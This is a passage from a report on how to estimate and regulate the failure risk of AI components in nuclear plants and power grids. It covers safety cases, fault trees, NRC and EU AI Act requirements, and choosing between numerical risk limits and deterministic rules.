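A safety case can include evidence that does not fit easily into a fault tree, such as a mathematical proof that the checker's code follows its rules. It also shows the reasons for trusting a number. A fault tree might include the checker's failure probability without showing that this figure assumes separate sensors. With that assumption written into the safety case, a reader could easily see that a shared sensor would undermine the argument.

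Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one false claim can invalidate a whole safety case, and that developers may define the setting so narrowly that they leave out awkward risks. A utility could, for example, write a sound safety case for mild weather and then run the system through a winter storm. Touzet and colleagues add that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. They cite Leveson, who would rather have assessors try to show that the system is unsafe.

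Some researchers have tried to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case, using the same arithmetic as for systems that can fail in many ways. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a probability of 99 per cent, the whole argument has a probability of about 90 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, each claim would need a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If the dependence between the claims is unknown, the overall probability in the first example can be anywhere from 90 to 99 per cent, so assuming independence is close to the most cautious choice here.

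Both groups of researchers want to use safety cases together with risk models. A risk model covers many ways a system could cause harm, including ones its designers would prefer not to discuss, and estimates which matter most. Its scenarios and estimates can then form part of the evidence in a safety case, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case can also inform a risk model. For example, if a safety case shows that an AI model has no access to switching commands, assessors can lower the probability of every pathway that needs such access.

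Either document can go out of date when a vendor retrains a model or a utility connects a new data source. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this by combining a safety case with performance indicators that engineers monitor in service. For the ten-function system, one indicator could be how many instructions the checker blocks each month. The estimates predict about seven, so 30 in one month would be a reason to re-examine the functions' failure rates before an unsafe instruction gets through.

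## What regulators ask for, and proposals for regulation

Nuclear regulators have long experience with PRA, so they would most likely be the first to set a rule on the failure probability of AI components. So far they have published design advice but no required failure probability. US agencies for other infrastructure and the EU tell operators or developers to assess their risks, but mostly let them decide how precise the assessment should be.

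### Advice from three nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States set out a shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They describe it as neither requirements nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two don't have to accept it.

The paper states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. The regulators say this is because engineers can't trace how a model's output follows from its inputs, the checks used on conventional software may not find all the errors, and a model that keeps learning makes its old test results obsolete. They also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give much assurance of safety.

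The statement is too strong if taken literally, because 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate of a fixed model in the conditions tested. But a plant's probabilistic risk assessment needs a failure rate for the conditions inside the plant, including those after an accident has begun, and that rate often has to be much lower. The nuclear industry has little operating experience with AI in safety roles from which to estimate it.

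The regulators therefore advise engineers to rely on the surrounding system. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, conventional limits on what the AI component can receive and send, and an independent system that can handle the component's failures. They expect the use of AI to be very hard to justify where a failure would have severe consequences that conventional equipment can't prevent.

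In a fault tree, an engineer can follow this advice by giving the AI component a failure probability of 1 and checking whether the rest of the system is good enough alone. Suppose that a dangerous rise in pressure occurs once in ten years, that an AI controller should correct it, and that a conventional shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 10,000. If the controller is assumed always to fail, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. If that meets the plant's target, the engineer doesn't need to estimate how reliably the controller corrects the pressure.

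The engineer still needs to know how often the controller causes a pressure rise. If it caused ten a year, the shutdown system would face about 100 times as many demands, and the accident rate would rise to about once in 1,000 years. The three regulators give a less obvious example, an AI system that analyzes turbine maintenance records and recommends which tasks to drop. Bad recommendations could make the turbine trip more often, and each trip could shut down the reactor and place a demand on its safety systems. The tool has no safety function, so a plant could easily class its failure as unimportant.

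The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Where a failure would be serious, the main question is whether anybody can check the AI's output before it takes effect. An engineer has time to check the output of a tool that helps design a safety system, but perhaps not the output of an algorithm that controls a plant from moment to moment.

Human checks can also get worse as the AI improves, because operators who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Suppose an AI component is wrong on 1 demand in 100 and the operator misses 1 error in 10, so 1 demand in 1,000 ends in an undetected error. A new version is wrong on only 1 demand in 1,000, but the operator now trusts it and misses half of its errors. The rate of undetected errors only halves, to 1 in 2,000, although the component makes a tenth as many errors. An analyst who assumed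 the operator still missed 1 error in 10 would have expected a rate of 1 in 10,000.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise that led to similar advice. Regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They concluded that being able to explain the AI's output isn't enough when a failure would have serious consequences, and suggested corroborating the output with fixed rules or physics models. They also considered using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, which needs more protection than simple monitoring because it removes some of the margin that would otherwise absorb an error. The exercise shows what regulators might ask for, but nobody tested whether the suggested safeguards work.

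### The US nuclear regulator in 2026

On its web page about AI, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, the NRC now mostly calls the technology "super intelligence". The page describes ordinary uses, such as sorting event reports and planning inspections, so the new name doesn't mean the agency is preparing for machines that outperform people at everything.

The page also summarises an October 2024 review of the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides. For example, some guides imply that a person will carry out an action, and some describe test programmes that could leave out AI. The review recommended new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe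 design, and AI used for calculations.

"Generally sufficient" means only that the rules can apply to AI. A rule that requires a reliable safety system applies to a trained model as well as to a relay, but applicants have no accepted way to show that the model is reliable. Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an assessment is complete. The working group still placed new rulemaking among its less desirable options, along with leaving everything unchanged and relying on AI standards from professional bodies. It preferred guidance, with each subject area choosing which kinds to use.

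The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) would set out how staff review PRAs and other systematic risk evaluations. The NRC held a public meeting on an early version in May and took comments on the draft until 21 September. The notice asking for comments doesn't mention AI, but reviewers would presumably use the same guidance for a PRA that includes an AI component. The guidance could therefore have more effect on how engineers assess AI than AI-specific proposals.

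The other change is Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors. Reckley (2026), in *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations*, explains that an applicant may use a PRA, other systematic evaluations or a combination. The applicant may also use simplified methods or worst-case bounds, but has to justify them and address the uncertainties. The choice is new, and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) reports that people in the industry are still asking how the other methods should work with a PRA or replace it. This flexibility could help an applicant who has good evidence about the worst an AI component can do but poor evidence about how often it will do it.

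### Other US infrastructure

In other sectors, the US government has had trouble getting even rough estimates. An October 2023 executive order told the federal agencies responsible for sectors such as water and energy to assess the risks of AI every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first 17 assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All identified uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks, and none measured both how likely an event was and how much harm it would do.

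As a result, no agency could fully match its safeguards to its risks. Suppose one failure has a 1 in 10 chance each year and would cost $1 million, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $1 billion. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $1 million, so the rarer failure deserves more attention. An agency that knew only the probabilities would rank the more likely failure first. If it knew only the costs, it would rank these two correctly, but it would also rank a $2 billion failure with a 1 in 10 million chance above both.

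The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and GAO partly blamed the Department of Homeland Security, which hadn't fully asked for these measurements in its guidance. The department issued a new template in August 2024 that still didn't fully cover likelihood, and agreed to fix the remaining gaps. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the department later paused a related infrastructure memorandum during a wider review. In February 2026 GAO's recommendation was still open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, more than three years after the first assessments were due.

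The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on advice for infrastructure operators. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a critical infrastructure profile, which adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to that field. The profile will address needs that include deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", where a system loses performance gradually instead of all at once. The note's examples include robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers and plant monitors that detect when conditions move outside the range engineers have verified.

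These features are close to what the nuclear regulators recommend. NIST's *Concept Note* asks for rigorous testing and measurable steps but doesn't mention failure probabilities. The profile is at an early stage, and the note's web page invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the profile. Those who join could ask NIST to define what counts as a demand and as a failure for common uses of AI, so that utilities could pool their records. Shared definitions would be useful even if NIST never recommended a particular failure rate.

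In a December 2026 study, Pendleton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment call on federal and state governments and businesses to apply established resilience practices to AI now, before the models are so embedded that changes become very expensive. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to cyberattacks since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s. The argument for acting early applies particularly to failure records, because a utility can log every demand from the first day at little cost but can't recover the demands it failed to log.

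They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and telecommunications. Analysts can easily leave this dependence out of a fault tree. If a utility's AI tool for restoring power runs in a data centre on the same grid, a blackout could disable the tool when the utility needs it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter requirements. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives as examples a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

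It is less clear how much of a grid's AI this covers. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. In the ten-function example, that description might cover the two monitors but not the demand forecast. But the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could include the function that recommends dispatch. If a utility treated only the monitors as high-risk, its formal assessment would omit the ten functions whose errors the monitors are supposed to catch.

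The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has to:

- keep a risk management process running for as long as the system is in use
- use suitable data, and document the design
- build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system
- achieve a suitable level of accuracy and robustness, for example with backup or fail-safe plans
- report serious incidents

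The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so providers must consider probability in some form when they assess risk. It also requires them to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. But the Act sets no failure rate. One provider could require a monitor to catch 95 per cent of errors and another 99.9 per cent, and each would have to show only that its threshold was appropriate. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define that numerically either.

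For infrastructure, the provider generally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Its duty to report disruptions of critical infrastructure covers only those that are serious and irreversible, which it must report within two days. A disturbance like the one in Virginia in July 2026, when operators restored the balance in nine minutes, might not qualify. Such events are much more common than irreversible ones, so they would provide most of the data for estimating failure rates.

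None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Utilities could use the extra 16 months to collect test results and operating records.

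### The code for general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models that a utility might build into its tools. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its chapter on safety applies to the most capable models and lists four main risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

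The code comes closer to requiring a PRA than the rules for infrastructure do. Developers who sign it commit to building scenarios for each risk, modelling them with state-of-the-art methods, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. But they can give the estimate as a probability distribution, a range (such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of a certain amount of damage), or just a qualitative rating such as "moderate". Developers also define the levels of risk that they consider acceptable.

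The code would therefore be of limited help to an engineer working on a fault tree. If a developer published the numbers from its risk model of cyberattacks, the engineer could use them in the branch for an attacker. They wouldn't show how often the developer's AI model gives a bad maintenance recommendation, because that depends on the utility's equipment, data and operators.

### Compulsory risk modelling

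Touzet and colleagues also outline how regulators could use risk models. Developers would have to model the risks of their systems and update the models as evidence came in. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. The main difference from the EU's approach is that society, through the regulator, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

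Regulators already have such limits in other fields. Under the NRC's safety goals, a nuclear plant should raise nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1 per cent. If 1 person in 2,000 dies in other accidents each year, the limit for the plant is 1 in 2 million. Reckley notes that applicants could use these goals to satisfy Part 53. Grid planners in much of North America have long aimed for enough generating capacity to keep shortages to no more than one day in ten years. That target does not cover errors by the software that runs the power plants.

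A limit also has to cover the total risk from all of a system's AI functions. If a regulator allowed each function a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a blackout, a utility with ten functions could have a total risk of nearly 1 in 1,000 and still comply. Its supplier could also make a non-compliant product pass by splitting it into smaller ones. The explanatory text of Part 53 avoids this problem by calling for measures that approximate the total risk from a facility. For a grid, the equivalent would be a limit on the probability of the top event, calculated from all the functions and the dependence between them.

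Audits could catch some of the errors described in earlier sections. An auditor can check whether the analyst multiplied the miss rates of two monitors that run on the same model, or counted 3,000 tests from a single summer as independent. Failures missing from the analysis are harder to catch, because auditors who start from the developer's fault tree could underestimate whatever it leaves out, as people did in the car experiment. A regulator could reduce this risk by having auditors list possible failures before they see the developer's list, although nobody has tested this on professional auditors. The regulator should also ask whether the auditors used the developer's AI model in the audit, since copies of a model tend to share errors.

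### Comparing an uncertain estimate with a limit

The hardest part of the proposal is comparing the estimate with the limit. In the ten-function example, the yearly chance of a damaging blackout was 1 in 4,600 with independent monitors and 1 in 290 with a beta factor measured on copies of one AI model. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the same design would pass or fail depending on the beta factor, which no utility has measured.

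Estimates that rely on expert judgement can have much wider ranges. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and an analyst's best guess is 1 in 100,000. The table compares two lognormal estimates based on that guess. In the first, the true value has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the guess in either direction. In the second, it has the same chance of being within a factor of 100.

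| | Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| High end of the range | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the true risk exceeds the limit | Less than 0.1% | About 20% |

The narrow estimate meets the limit whichever figure the regulator uses. The wide estimate's median is well below the limit, but its average is five times the limit. If a rule doesn't specify which figure to use, developers could choose one that passes.

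A limit on the median ignores how uncertain the estimate is, so a developer would gain nothing by testing more. The average takes uncertainty into account, but in the wide estimate about 88 per cent of it comes from the worst 5 per cent of possibilities, which experts know least about. Two careful teams that disagree only about those possibilities could get averages on opposite sides of the limit. A limit on the high end of the range has a similar weakness, but it rewards developers for gathering evidence. It also rewards them for claiming more certainty than they have, and experts' ranges are usually too narrow already.

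A regulator could instead allow three outcomes. The system passes if the whole range lies below the limit and fails if the whole range lies above it. If the range includes the limit, the developer has to gather more evidence or add protection. Many estimates for AI components would probably fall in this third group, so the limit would seldom decide a case by itself, but it would still show which missing number to measure.

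A developer who can't show through more analysis that a system meets the limit may be able to do so by adding protection. If the developer of the uncertain system adds a conventional safeguard that stops 99 per cent of the dangerous failures, every figure in the right-hand column except the chance of exceeding the limit falls by a factor of 100. The high end drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The ratio between the high and low ends stays the same, but the whole range is now below the limit. As with the limit checker, this works only if the safeguard fails independently of the AI component.

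### Numerical limits and deterministic requirements

A numerical limit lets a regulator compare an AI component with the equipment or staff it would replace, and add up risks from many sources. It can also expose a bad estimate. Boeing's estimate for its 787 batteries was specific enough for two early failures to discredit it, whereas a statement that the risk was "acceptable" would have been harder to refute.

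But the batteries were in service by then, and Boeing had used the estimate to seek certification. A company that needs an estimate below a limit has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that produce one. Auditors can challenge these assumptions, but when there is little data, they may have only their own guesses to offer instead.

A deterministic requirement avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on an estimate. Grid planners already apply one to equipment, called the N-1 rule, which requires the system to keep running after it loses any single major component. Under this rule, planners would consider the loss of one AI controller but might overlook a bad update that reaches all of them. A regulator could instead treat all copies of one model as a single component, and require the grid to keep running if they all stopped or gave wrong outputs at the same time. A utility can check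 this in simulation without knowing how likely such a failure is.

Another kind of requirement limits the damage a failure can do. An early draft of Part 53 included an alternative to PRA for reactors that could release little radiation. As Reckley describes it, the applicant would have analysed a worst-case accident and shown that the dose outside the site stayed within 2.5 rem over the first year, about eight times what an average American receives from natural sources. The applicant could then have spent less effort estimating how often accidents happen. The NRC removed this option from the final rule, but a grid regulator could borrow the idea and cap how much load one AI model can disconnect. The cap would have to cover all copies of the model together, since 100 controllers with a limit of 50 megawatts each could still disconnect 5,000 megawatts.

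Deterministic requirements protect only against the conditions their writers anticipated, such as the large pipe breaks that reactor designers once concentrated on. They also don't specify how much protection is enough. A utility could comply with every rule while adding a third backup against an unlikely failure and leaving a more likely one without any.

These weaknesses are a good reason to combine the two approaches, as Part 53 does by requiring both defence in depth and measures of total risk. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose a related system for AI that monitors or controls physical infrastructure. They argue that such AI handles cascading failures and crises unlike its training data poorly, so its autonomy should be limited. They describe four modes of human oversight and assign them to sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity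 of the consequences. A regulator would therefore need at least a rough estimate of risk to choose the mode, even if the limits on autonomy were deterministic.

For a grid, a regulator could start with requirements that don't need a failure rate for the AI component, such as surviving the loss of every copy of a model and keeping a conventional fallback. The utility would then use a PRA to look for failures the requirements don't cover and to decide which protections to improve first. A numerical limit could apply at once to parts with good data, such as a conventional checker that has passed 30,000 tests. The regulator could extend the limit to the AI components once utilities had logged enough demands to narrow the range of the estimates from several powers of ten to one power of ten or less.
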